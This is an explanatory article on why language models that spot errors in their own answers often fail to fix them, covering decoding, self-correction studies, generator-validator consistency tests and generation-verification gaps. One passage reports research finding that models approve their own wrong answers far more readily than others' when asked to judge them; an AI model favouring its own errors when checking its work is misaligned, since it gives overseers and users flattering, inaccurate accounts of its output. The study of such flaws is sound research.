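# Language models that identify errors in their own output but fail to fix them

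## What it means to find an error and not fix it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing and then to follow instructions, and people use it to answer questions, write code and solve mathematical problems. When a user asks a model to check one of its own wrong answers, it may correctly reply that the answer contains an error but then fail to produce a right one. A model may also judge its own wrong answer to be correct and then write the right one on a second try.

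A model writes its answer and its verdict on that answer separately, starting from different text. This makes both patterns less odd than they would be in a person who either knows the answer or does not.

### How a model writes an answer

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, use the opening "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four tokens: "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A separate rule picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities from the longer text. An answer of three hundred tokens takes three hundred such rounds. The probability of the whole answer is the product of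 the probabilities of its tokens:

P(answer | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × P(w₃ | prompt, w₁, w₂) × …

The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "the" would follow the example about one time in three. A setting called temperature, which divides the scores before they are converted to probabilities, adjusts how random the draw is. In the textbook's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Many systems also exclude the least probable tokens. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the two usual methods: top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add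 up to p.

How a model picks each token affects what a corrected answer shows. Under sampling, a second attempt at a question can be right by luck, even if neither the model nor a person found the first error. Under greedy decoding, the same prompt yields the same answer, so a changed answer has to come from a changed prompt, such as one with an added request to check.

Suppose a model is asked how many pencils a teacher has left after buying 7 boxes of 12 and giving away 15. The correct working is 7 × 12 = 84 and 84 − 15 = 69, but the model begins with "7 × 12 = 74". Each token is "irrevocably appended" to what came before, as *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) puts it, so the model generates every later token from text that includes 74. The natural continuation is 74 − 15 = 59. The model can still say that 74 was a mistake and continue from 84, but it cannot delete the number.

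Some systems can replace text they have already written. Diffusion language models fill in masked tokens over several passes, and *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) explains that they can mask an early token again and replace it. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) keeps left-to-right writing but trains a model to produce a reset marker. The software then drops the text before the marker from what the user receives, but that text stays in the model's input while it writes the replacement.

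A model has more text to work from when it judges an answer than when it writes one. When it picks "74", it has not yet written the subtraction or the total. When a user later asks whether the solution is right, the whole solution is in the input, and the model can work backwards to find that 59 + 15 is 74, which is not a multiple of 12. So a correct verdict on a finished answer does not show that the model had the same information while it was writing. It may have found the error only because it could read the finished text.

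A model's verdict on its own answer is also text it generates. Jurafsky and Martin show how a model can classify a sentence as positive or negative by comparing the probabilities of those two words as the next token, and a verdict works the same way with "correct" and "incorrect". Basic next-token training doesn't tie either word to the facts. As Aboulalaâ (2026) writes in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, high probability "means typical, not correct". Later training that rewards right answers can make true verdicts more likely on the tasks it covers, but a model can still write "incorrect" because admitting an error is a typical reply to a request to double-check.

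Most current models write out intermediate steps before answering, which is called chain of thought. This helps because each step becomes input for the next. For example, a model that has written 84 can then subtract from it. Developers train reasoning models to write long reasoning before they answer, using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards outputs which reach good results. This reasoning can contain several attempts at one problem, with remarks like "Wait" between them. Because an answer, the model's judgment of it and the revision can all appear in one continuous text, a tester has to decide which part counts as the model's answer.

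### Revising with and without outside help

Researchers use "self-correction" for a wide range of procedures. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, describes a common form with three stages: an initial response, feedback on it, and a refined response. Some procedures skip the feedback and ask directly for a better answer. The feedback may come from outside the model, for example from running code the model wrote, from a search engine or from a person.

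In intrinsic self-correction, the model has only the question, its own first answer and a request to revise, with no external feedback. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) calls this the more direct test of what a model can do alone, since a model can improve with external feedback without recognising its mistake. For example, if a calculator returns the correct answer, 84, that result exposes the error and supplies most of the correction.

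Oracle labels help the model in a subtler way. An oracle label is outside information, supplied during a test, about whether an answer is right. If the tester asks for a revision only when the label is "wrong", the model has no chance to change a right answer to a wrong one, and the request itself reveals that the answer contains an error.

### Detection, location and correction

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) divides self-correction into three abilities. They apply to a solution with steps s₁ to sₙ that ends in an answer A different from the correct answer A*. Detection means classifying the solution as incorrect. Localization means identifying the step k where the first error occurs. Correction means producing a new solution that ends in A*.

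Li also uses separate prompts for detection and correction. The detection prompt requires a verdict of correct or incorrect, a level of confidence and a brief explanation. The correction prompt instructs the model to verify its previous solution and correct any errors, which it can do without stating a verdict. A detection rate should be read alongside the share of correct answers that the model labels incorrect, because a model that labels every answer incorrect detects every error but gives its user no information.

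With detection on one side and correction on the other, the wrong answer of 59 pencils can go four ways:

| | The second answer is 69 | The second answer is not 69 |
|---|---|---|
| **The model calls 59 wrong** | Detected and fixed: it writes that 7 × 12 is 84, then gives 69 | Detected, not fixed: it writes that 59 is wrong, then gives 67, or 59 again |
| **The model calls 59 right** | Missed but fixed: it approves the solution, then works the problem again and gets 69 | Missed and not fixed: it approves the solution and gives 59 again |

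A model can detect an error and still fail to fix it in several ways. It may recompute 7 × 12 as 82 and arrive at 67, which is a miscorrection because it replaces one wrong answer with another. It may give 59 again. Or it may blame the wrong step, claiming that 74 − 15 is 61 and leaving the 74 unchanged, in which case it has detected an error but failed to locate it. Even a model that identifies the right step may not fix the error, because it still has to multiply 7 by 12 correctly.

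Knowing that an answer is wrong helps a model more when there are fewer alternatives. In the pencil problem, it rules out 59 but leaves every other number. In a true-or-false question, it leaves only one answer, so a model that calls "true" wrong and then writes "true" again is much harder to explain.

In the missed but fixed case, a model corrects an error it did not detect. This can happen when it re-solves the problem from the start, which does not depend on its judgment of the first attempt. *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, in Communications of the ACM, reports the view of Ryo Kamoi, the survey's first author, that a model must be able to detect an error before it can correct it. This common assumption holds for repairs that start from the error, but not for re-solving. Suppose a model, under sampling, gets the pencil problem right in 60 of 100 fresh attempts. If it makes a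 fresh attempt after every wrong answer, about 60 percent of those answers will become right, whether or not it judged them wrong. Stav and colleagues describe a related possibility for word games, where a second pass may act as a second opinion on competing moves instead of a search for mistakes.

The same doubt applies to apparent success. A model can flag 59 as an error, rework the problem and reach 69, even though it would have reached 69 without the flag. The table shows that the model flagged the error and corrected it, but not whether the flag caused the correction.

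An error that the model neither finds nor fixes is the easiest of the four cases to explain. If the model reliably calculates 7 × 12 as 74, its check will be wrong for the same reason its answer was.

### Where knowledge of an error can show

So far, "the model calls 59 wrong" has meant that it says so when asked directly. A tester poses the pencil problem in one prompt (a generator query) and asks in another (a validator query) whether 59 is correct. If the two prompts run as separate conversations, only the text that the tester copies across passes between them, so even a correct verdict can't change the answer unless the tester copies it back.

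A remark inside the answer, such as "Wait, 7 × 12 is 84", can change the result because the model computes every later token from text that includes it. The model may still write the uncorrected answer, 59. The word "Wait" alone is also weak evidence that the model has found an error, since a model trained on long reasoning may produce it routinely, even after correct steps.

The third place is the network's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes for each token on the way to its probabilities. Readers of the output don't see them, but researchers can train a simple classifier called a probe to read information from them. The activations might distinguish right answers from wrong ones even where the model writes no verdict or a mistaken one. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) describes a direction in the activations of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, that tracks whether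 the model's current approach is on course. The reading along this direction drops just before remarks such as "Wait" or "Actually".

That pattern follows the model's confidence, and a confident model can be wrong. A probe that picks out wrong answers shows that the activations contain information about errors, but not that the rest of the network uses it to choose the next token. Testing that requires changing the activations and observing the output.

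### Why checking looked easier than writing

Much of the work on self-correction started from a 2022 hypothesis that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them. A similar gap exists in the computer science problem of Boolean satisfiability, where finding true-or-false values that make a long formula true can take an enormous search, but checking a proposed set of values takes one pass through the formula. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, gave everyday examples in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play themselves, and buyers can compare phones they couldn't build. Leike also listed exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a signature is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether a block of data is an encrypted dog picture.

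Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the intuition a mathematical form. They set up a yes-or-no task, "Is it valid?", in which half the items are valid statements and half are errors drawn at random. They turn the language model into a classifier by calling a statement valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors and |V| the number of valid statements. They then prove that

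generation error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and is normally small after basic training. If the last two terms are close to zero, a model that misclassifies 10 percent of items must produce errors at least 20 percent of the time. Birthdays show why. If a person's birthday never appeared in the training data, a guess at the date is right about one time in 365, while a guess on the yes-or-no task is right half the time. Part of the apparent ease of checking is only that there are fewer ways to be wrong.

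The inequality implies that a model that classifies poorly will also write poorly, though one that classifies well may still do so. The classification it concerns uses a threshold on probabilities, and the verdict a model writes when asked may be better or worse than the threshold's. The result therefore does not guarantee that a model's stated verdicts will be better than its answers. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that self-correction methods usually assume they will be, but also points to tasks where the answers are better.

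A model can learn to verify answers without learning to generate them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves this for models that judge a response by the probabilities they assign to it. Suppose such a model gives a problem's one right answer a probability of 0.1 percent and each of 9,990 wrong answers 0.01 percent. The right answer is ten times as likely as any wrong one, so the model will pick it from any pair that includes it, but sampling will produce it only about once in a thousand attempts.

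## Checking whether a model agrees with its own answers

A tester can check whether a model agrees with its own answers without knowing the correct ones. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8?" with 15, then replied "False" when asked whether 7+8=15 was true or false. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) tests for this kind of contradiction by measuring generator-validator consistency, the percentage of items on which a model's verdict agrees with the answer it gave.

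### How the test works

In the simplest version of this check, the tester copies the model's answer to a generator query into a validator query and counts how often the model labels it correct. A model that replies "correct" to everything would score 100 percent, even if its answers were random. Li and colleagues prevent this in two ways.

The first is to vary the generator query. The tester asks for a right answer on some items and a deliberately wrong one on others, at random, and the validator query doesn't reveal which. Let r be 1 if the tester asked for a right answer and −1 if the tester asked for a wrong one. Let v be 1 if the model's verdict is "true" and −1 if it is "false". Each item then scores

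c = 1 if r = v, and c = 0 otherwise

and the consistency score is the average of c over all items. A model that always replies "true" now agrees with itself only where r = 1, which is about half the time.

One item is the subtraction 89,541 − 9,374. The model wrote 80,167 as its correct answer and 98,815 as its incorrect one. The validator query contained 80,167, and the model had to say whether the computation was true or false. It replied "True", which matches r = 1, so the item scores 1. If the query had contained 98,815, the model would have had to reply "False" to score 1.

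The second way is to shuffle the options in the validator query. When asked for Bruce Willis's real first name, the model gave Walter as the correct answer and John as a misleading one. The validator query then listed John as option A and Walter as option B, and the model chose B, matching its earlier answer. Because the order is random, a model that always picks A scores about 50 percent.

When a test also asks a model for deliberately wrong answers, the overall score doesn't show how often the model rejects the answers it gave in earnest. A model could score 75 percent by accepting all its earnest answers and half its deliberate errors, or by rejecting half its earnest answers and all its deliberate errors. A tester who wants to know how often a model calls its earnest answers wrong should report results for earnest answers and deliberate errors separately.

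### Scores from 2023 to 2026

Li and colleagues ran the test in June 2023, with these results in percent:

| | Factual questions | Style rewriting | Arithmetic | Plan arithmetic | Conflicting instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5** | 89.6 | 92.6 | 67.7 | 66.0 | 79.6 | 79.1 |
| **text-davinci-003** | 86.9 | 85.7 | 84.4 | 60.0 | 68.0 | 77.0 |
| **GPT-4** | 95.3 | 94.3 | 75.6 | 62.0 | 52.0 | 75.8 |
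| **Alpaca-30B** | 79.9 | 74.6 | 53.9 | 50.2 | 49.0 | 59.9 |

The average for Alpaca-30B, an open model, includes a sixth task on harmful questions, where it scored 51.6. The OpenAI models gave the same stock reply to every harmful question, so they have no score on that task. In plan arithmetic, the model must change one number in an equation such as 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 to reach a new total. In the last task, it must write in the voice of a persona whose beliefs conflict with the assignment.

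Chance is 50 percent, so GPT-4's average is only about halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. GPT-4 almost always agreed with its own answers about facts, but it did little better than chance on conflicting instructions.

Reasoning models did much better on a similar test in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025). A model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme, and the researchers asked it in a separate query whether the text was an example. They doubled the rate of disagreement, so that 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means chance. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. Reasoning models did not keep this advantage on a second test, in which models wrote new exam-style questions, answered them and graded the answers. On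 that test, o3-mini scored 0.66 and DeepSeek-R1 0.50, where 1 again means chance.

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) gave twelve tests of this kind to ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On their scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When the task was to write a valid example of a concept and then judge it, GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.91. Both scored much lower when they had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then solve it. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 (standard error 0.16) and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.31 (standard error 0.21), so neither was clearly above chance.

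Some of these scores may reflect a tendency to approve most of what the model reads. Mistral Large scored 0.64 when it had to write a valid example and then recognise it as valid, but −0.44 when it had to write an invalid example and then reject it. A model that is bad at writing invalid examples would also produce this pattern.

### Which side is wrong

When a model rejects its own genuine attempt at a question with one right answer, either the attempt or the rejection is wrong, and the tester cannot tell which from the consistency score.

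In one sample item from Li and colleagues, the model was told to write about the benefits of the Second Amendment as an advocate for gun control. It wrote that the right to bear arms is critical. When asked which persona was more likely to have written this, it chose an advocate for the Second Amendment. This answer was correct because the model hadn't followed the instruction to write as a gun control advocate.

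Mancoridis and colleagues give an example of the opposite. Claude wrote a question asking how two people are related if one person's father's grandfather was the brother of the other person's mother's grandfather. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but rejected that answer when asked to grade it.

The "none of the above" test can also fail when the model rewrites the question badly, because one of the original options may still be correct. If the model then picks that option, the test marks it as inconsistent even though it answered its own question correctly.

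Models can also keep accepting an old answer after they have learned to give a new one. *The Future of Facts* trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and then on a changed version of each fact. When asked the question, the models gave the new answer, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one. If a test included only the new answer, these models would appear consistent, even though their approval no longer distinguishes the current fact from the outdated one.

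GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a weaker form of this when asked whether a song held a particular place in the Billboard Hot 100 in a particular week. They rejected a wrong song less often if it had held the same place in a neighbouring week than if it was a random song from the top ten.

### Wrong twice

A model that outputs 7 × 12 = 74 and then marks that answer correct is consistent on that item, even though it is wrong. If models often repeat their mistakes when checking, a high consistency score is poor evidence that their answers are right.

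*Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that models are especially likely to approve their own errors. Six models each judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, some their own and some from the other five. They judged each answer in a fresh conversation, without being told which model had written it. After adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high when the judge had written it.

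Stable errors also appear without a validator query. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on several versions of financial exam questions, for example reworded, translated or with the options shuffled. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 60 percent came from items on which the model's answers agreed closely across versions. In 78 percent of those cases, every version produced the same wrong answer. The odds of an error were about eight times as high where the answers varied, so agreement was still some evidence that an answer was right. Keeping only the consistent items would have cut the error rate from 8.7 to 5.8 percent, but asking again would not have exposed most of the remaining errors.

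Mancoridis and Hitzig compared ten models and found that the more consistent ones tended to repeat more medical mistakes from a set that clinicians had confirmed, even after accounting for scores on a medical exam. The evidence is limited because the link held between models but not between concepts within one model, and it shrank substantially when the researchers left out the test on incomplete explanations, one of twelve. Even so, the finding is a reason not to use a model's agreement with itself as grounds for choosing it for medical use.

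### Training a model to agree with itself

Li and colleagues also used the test to produce training data. They collected answers and verdicts from Alpaca-30B, discarded every pair in which the two disagreed, and trained the model on the rest. They then repeated the process with the trained model. This method, consistency fine-tuning, doesn't need labels showing which answers are correct. For comparison, they also trained Alpaca-30B on the unfiltered pairs.

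Averaged over the six tasks, the results were as follows. Answer quality means accuracy on some tasks and a rating by GPT-4 on others.

| | Before training | All pairs | Consistent pairs, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Consistency** | 65.1 | 63.4 | 85.9 | 93.0 | 94.1 |
| **Answer quality** | 63.9 | 64.2 | 76.4 | 77.5 | 73.9 |
| **Verdict accuracy** | 79.9 | 81.1 | 87.2 | 88.3 | 88.4 |

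These figures differ slightly from the paper's headline claims. The abstract reports that consistency rose from 60 to 93 percent, but the 60 comes from plain prompts. In the training experiments, the model wrote out its reasoning on the two arithmetic tasks, which raised the starting consistency to 65.1 percent. The gain from that baseline over three rounds is 29 points. The abstract also reports gains of 16 percent for answers and 6.3 percent for verdicts, while the introduction reports 14 and 6.5. Averaging the results for the six tasks gives gains of about 14 and 8 points after two rounds.

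Training on all the pairs changed little, so most of the improvement came from the filter. The filter helps because answers the model approves are right more often than answers it rejects. On factual questions, the consistent set scored 10 percent higher than the inconsistent set. But the filter also keeps every pair in which the model approved a wrong answer. *Position* (2026) argues for training models to be self-consistent. It describes this kind of training as moving a model towards a nearby consistent version of itself, but its description does not require that version to be correct.

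The gains in answer quality were also uneven. Much of the average gain came from conflicting instructions, where the score rose from 41.8 to 85.5 in two rounds. On factual questions it rose only from 66.3 to 67.3. In plan arithmetic, the share of right answers fell from 62.5 to 47.5 percent between the second and third rounds, but the consistency score did not reflect this decline and stayed at about 97 percent.

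The model's first answer improved in this experiment. Unlike reinforcement learning for self-correction, the method does not train a model to revise an answer after rejecting it.

### Comparing scores for many answers

The yes-or-no test covers only the answers that a model produces. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a model's two ways of scoring an answer agree over a whole set of candidates. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, answers yes when asked whether a poodle is a mammal. But when it has to complete "A poodle is a kind of", it gives "mammal" a low probability compared with the right answers to similar prompts. It also answers no when asked whether olives are fruit, even though "fruit" is its most likely completion for olives.

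For each candidate, the researchers computed two numbers:

generator score = log [P(answer) / (1 − P(answer))]

validator score = log [P(yes) / P(no)]

P(answer) is the probability of the answer's first token after the generator query. P(yes) and P(no) come from the validator query. The researchers measured the correlation between the two scores, with 100 as a perfect correlation. They also measured it separately among right and wrong answers, because any two scores that separate right answers from wrong ones will correlate to some extent. For Gemma-2-2B on categories such as poodle and mammal, the correlation was 76.4 overall, but 54.8 among right answers and 45.1 among wrong ones.

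Their training method, also called RankAlign, takes two candidates that the generator ranks clearly differently and trains the validator to rank them in the same order. The loss for each pair is

−log σ(β × [log P(yes | higher-ranked answer) − log P(yes | lower-ranked answer)])

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to a difference. The loss falls as "yes" becomes more likely for the higher-ranked answer than for the other.

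RankAlign raised the correlation by 31.8 points on average across models and tasks. On the category task it reached 94.2, while the researchers' version of consistency fine-tuning left it at 73.0, slightly below the untrained model. But closer agreement sometimes came with lower accuracy. For Gemma-2-2B on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the correlation among right answers rose from 19.4 to 56.8, but the share of right answers that the generator ranked among its top 100 tokens fell from 88.6 to 44.5 percent, and the share the validator accepted fell from 63.7 to 39.8 percent. The Llama models in the study lost little generator accuracy on the same questions.

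### Allowing for how common an answer is

Another problem is that the two scores can differ even when the generator and validator are both good. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" both correctly name a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart, so a good validator should accept both. But a good generator will write "heart attack" far more often, because people do. Similarly, helium and oganesson are both noble gases, but almost nobody asked for an example would name oganesson.

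*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a definition of a consistent agent. An agent with a settled list of the responses it considers valid is consistent if its validator accepts exactly those responses and its generator gives some probability to each of them and none to any other. The probabilities need not be equal. If the agent is unsure which list is right, it spreads its belief over many lists, and the validator's probability that a response is valid is the total probability of the lists that include it. A consistent agent can still be wrong about which responses are valid.

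Call the validator's probability for a response V. When asked for a right answer, the agent produces the response with probability

G = V × a

where a is how often, on average, it picks the response when it considers it valid. When asked for a wrong answer, it produces the same response with probability

G′ = (1 − V) × b

where b is how often it picks the response when it considers it invalid. Dividing one by the other and rearranging gives

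V / (1 − V) = (G / G′) × (b / a)

If a common phrase is equally likely to come up in both situations, a and b are about the same and cancel out, so the validator's odds should match G / G′. Suppose a model gives "heart attack" a probability of 0.5 when asked for a right answer and 0.005 when asked for a wrong one, and gives "myocardial infarction" 0.05 and 0.0005. "Heart attack" is ten times as likely in both cases, but the ratio is 100 for each term, so the corrected score treats them as equally valid. The researchers could not measure a and b in a real model, so the cancellation remains an assumption.

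Their training method, FLORA, uses this corrected score to train the generator to rank responses as the validator does, which is the opposite direction from RankAlign. It compares only responses to the same prompt and also trains on labeled examples. One version estimates G′ by asking the model for a wrong answer. Another, which needs less computation, replaces G′ with the probability of the response without any prompt.

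The correction alone removed part of the apparent disagreement. On a test of following detailed instructions, the version that needs less compute raised the correlation for Gemma-2-9b from 16.3 to 44.0 before any training. But on Python exercises, it lowered the correlation for Gemma-4-31b from 34.1 to 22.4.

After training with FLORA, the correlation on the instruction task rose to 62.8. The researchers also measured how often the generator's corrected score ranks a right response above a wrong one, where 50 percent is chance. On the Python exercises, this figure was 94.2 percent for Gemma-4-31b with FLORA, against 86.9 for the best earlier method. FLORA came first in four of the six combinations of model and task and tied in one. In the sixth, plain training on correct examples scored 94.1, against 88.9 for FLORA. The validator's accuracy held steady or improved.

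These results concern fixed sets of responses, many of them written by other models. Rodriguez and colleagues did not show that FLORA changes the single answer a model gives under greedy decoding. A model could learn to rank a right answer above more of the wrong ones and still give the same wrong answer. Rodriguez and colleagues also chose tasks on which the validator was already better than the generator. Where the validator is worse, the same training could lead the generator to repeat the validator's mistakes.

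## Comparing how well a model judges with how well it produces

A generator-validator consistency score measures how often a model's verdicts agree with its answers, but not whether the verdicts are more accurate than the answers. The two accuracies are hard to compare directly. Suppose a model answers 40 percent of arithmetic problems correctly and gives the right verdict on 78 percent of its answers. These figures don't establish that it judges better than it calculates, because a coin toss would give the right verdict half the time but random guessing would solve almost none of the problems.

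Researchers avoid this problem by using the model's verdicts to select answers. The model answers each question several times, and the researchers keep the answers it approves. The generation-verification gap is how much more often the approved answers are right than the model's answers overall.

### Measuring what the verdicts add

Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 40 are right. When asked to check them, it accepts 90 percent of the right answers and 30 percent of the wrong ones, which is 36 right and 18 wrong. So 36 of the 54 accepted answers, or 67 percent, are right, which is 27 percentage points higher than the 40 percent for all 100 answers.

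In general, let p be the share of answers that are right, t the share of right answers that the model accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

share of accepted answers that are right = p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

and subtracting p gives the gap. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call this difference verifier gain. It is positive whenever the model accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The accuracy of the verdicts can't replace it. A model that gets 95 percent of its answers right can approve everything and be 95 percent accurate as a judge, but its verdicts add nothing.

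The 67 percent figure applies only if the model keeps trying until it accepts an answer. Suppose instead that it gets two attempts at each question, and the tester takes the one the model accepts, or picks at random if it accepts both or neither. The same judging ability would then raise the share of right answers from 40 to only about 54 percent. Even a perfect judge would reach 64 percent, because both attempts would be wrong on 36 percent of the questions. Gaps from studies that drew different numbers of answers are therefore not directly comparable.

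The calculation also assumes that every question is equally hard. Suppose instead that the model always gets the same 40 of 100 questions right and the other 60 wrong. With the same verdicts, 67 percent of the accepted answers would still be right, but only because the model approves its answers to the easy questions more often. Retrying would never get it past 40 correct answers. A fair test has to compare different answers to the same question.

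Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, build this into a formal definition. A model f answers question x with answer y with probability f(y | x). A judge g gives each answer a score û(x, y), and a rule w turns the score into a weight. Reweighting the answers to each question gives a new distribution:

f_w(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) × w(û(x, y))

gap(f, g) = J(f_w) − J(f)

The sign ∝ means the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1 for each question, and J is the average quality of the answers over all questions. The simplest rule gives a weight of 1 to answers that score above a threshold and 0 to the rest, which discards them. When f and g are the same model, the gap measures how much the model gains from scoring its own answers.

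Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the room left for improvement. If every question were like the example, the relative gap would be 27 points out of a possible 60, or about 0.44. A model that is right 99 percent of the time can gain at most one point, and its errors are probably subtle. The plain gap would therefore make its judgment look worse than it is.

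By either definition, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a gap of zero, even if it correctly judges that answer wrong every time. The gap shows whether the model's verdicts can be used to select a better answer from among its own outputs, so it doesn't count errors that the model detects but has no better answer for.

### Answers, verdicts and critiques

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI made an early version of this measurement in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained each model to write answers, judge whether an answer had flaws, and write critiques naming a flaw. Each model learned all three tasks together, so a difference in performance between tasks would not come from comparing different models.

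The main task was to summarize one aspect of a passage. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned the kingdom was in a video game. The researchers also used four tasks that a program could mark: adding six-digit numbers, alphabetizing words, answering reading questions from the RACE test, and solving 3-SAT, a form of the Boolean satisfiability problem.

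They scored all three abilities by the quality of the answers that resulted:

- Generation is the average quality of a single answer.
- Discrimination is the quality of the answer the model prefers out of two, going by how likely it thinks each is to have flaws.
- Critique is the quality of the preferred answer out of two when the model writes a critique of each, and a person or a program judges whether the critique is valid and how serious the flaw is.

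Discrimination and critique both beat generation, except on tasks the models could not do at all. Discrimination beat critique on the summaries and 3-SAT but trailed it on addition and RACE. On the summaries, its lead over critique changed little as the models got larger.

Saunders and colleagues took this lead as a sign that models have relevant knowledge that they cannot or do not express in a critique. A model may judge a summary to be flawed without being able to name the flaw, just as it may detect an error in a calculation without locating it.

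A model can rank answers well without knowing what is wrong with them. Saunders and colleagues suggest that their models, which had learned from human-written summaries, might recognize a writer's style and guess that this writer makes more mistakes. The marking, on the other hand, can favor critique, because a model can offer a critique it has little confidence in, and the person or program marking it will reject it if it is wrong. Discrimination is not scored this way, so some of critique's lead on addition and RACE could come from the marking.

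### The claim that production outruns understanding

A year later, West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, argued for something that sounds like the reverse: models learn to produce expert-like work without the understanding that a person would need to produce it. They state the hypothesis as

if g(human) = g(model), then u(human) − u(model) > ε

where g is a score for generating, u is a score for understanding and ε is a reasonably large margin. In other words, a person who writes as well as the model should understand clearly better than the model does.

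"The Generative AI Paradox" tested models' understanding in two ways. In the selective test, a model chose the right response from a list. In the interrogative test, it answered questions about its own writing. For example, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, and then answered that they had sketched only one design.

The selective test covered 13 language datasets, including dialogue, summaries and common-sense questions. A dataset supported the hypothesis if a model did at least as well as people at writing responses but worse than people at choosing them. At least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed this pattern on 10 of the 13 datasets, and both did on 7.

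When GPT-4 had to pick the right summary of a news article, it scored 100 percent if the wrong options were about something else, but 19 percent if they were wrong in subtle ways. People's scores stayed high. The right option was a summary written by a person, so GPT-4's drop doesn't show how well it would choose among its own summaries.

These results do not directly contradict those of Saunders and colleagues, because West and colleagues compare models with people. A model and a person might each get 40 percent of their answers right. If the model's verdicts raise its score to 67 percent and the person's raise theirs to 90, the model has a large generation-verification gap but still judges worse than the person.

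The image experiments in the same study are a real case of this. The models that chose images were right more often than the model that drew them, but chose less well than people. West and colleagues counted this as support because they assumed that an average person would draw worse pictures than the image generator Midjourney. In the interrogative test, they similarly assumed that people can answer simple questions about their own writing.

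### Choosing among a model's own answers

Neither study settles how well an ordinary model chooses among its own attempts, because Saunders and colleagues specially trained their models to find flaws, and the selective test used answers from elsewhere. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models on this task. Each model answered a question several times, then saw all its answers in one prompt and chose the best. The study compared the chosen answer's score with that of an answer picked at random from the same set.

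The models' choices were hardly better than random on grade-school math, trivia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and following instructions. In 54 of 56 comparisons, any advantage over random answers was small enough to be due to chance. The two exceptions were both on trivia, where Llama-2-70B gained 3.2 points and GPT-3.5 gained 2.1. Some models did worse when they chose. For example, the chat version of Llama-2-70B fell from 42.5 to 36.6 percent on the math problems.

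This is weaker evidence against self-judgment than it looks. GPT-4 already got 93.6 percent of the math problems right, so it had little room to improve, and choosing among its own answers raised its score to 94.3 percent. The strongest models gained slightly on nearly every task, which suggests that their choices carried some information. The scoring also penalized the models slightly, because a reply that didn't name one of the options received the score of the model's worst answer, though this usually happened in fewer than 5 percent of cases.

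Jiang and colleagues then made the wrong answers easier to spot. For trivia, they replaced the wrong answers with correct answers to other questions, and for math, they multiplied or divided them by 100. The models then chose much more accurately. This result and GPT-4's fall from 100 to 19 percent show that a judging score is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports where the wrong answers came from. A model's own errors are hard for it to spot because they were plausible enough for it to write.

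Song and colleagues found larger gains with a different procedure. They used only base models, which are trained only to predict text. They drew 128 answers to each question and had the model score them one at a time. On math problems, medium and large models gained from their own scores if they wrote out some reasoning before scoring. The smallest models mostly gained nothing. Llama-2-7B did not gain on grade-school math in either study.

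Song and colleagues found that the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used to train the model, at least under the better ways of asking for a verdict, but the plain gap did not. They also had different models judge each other, which separates two effects that are mixed together when a model judges itself. A stronger judge increased the gap, and a stronger writer reduced it because its errors were harder to find.

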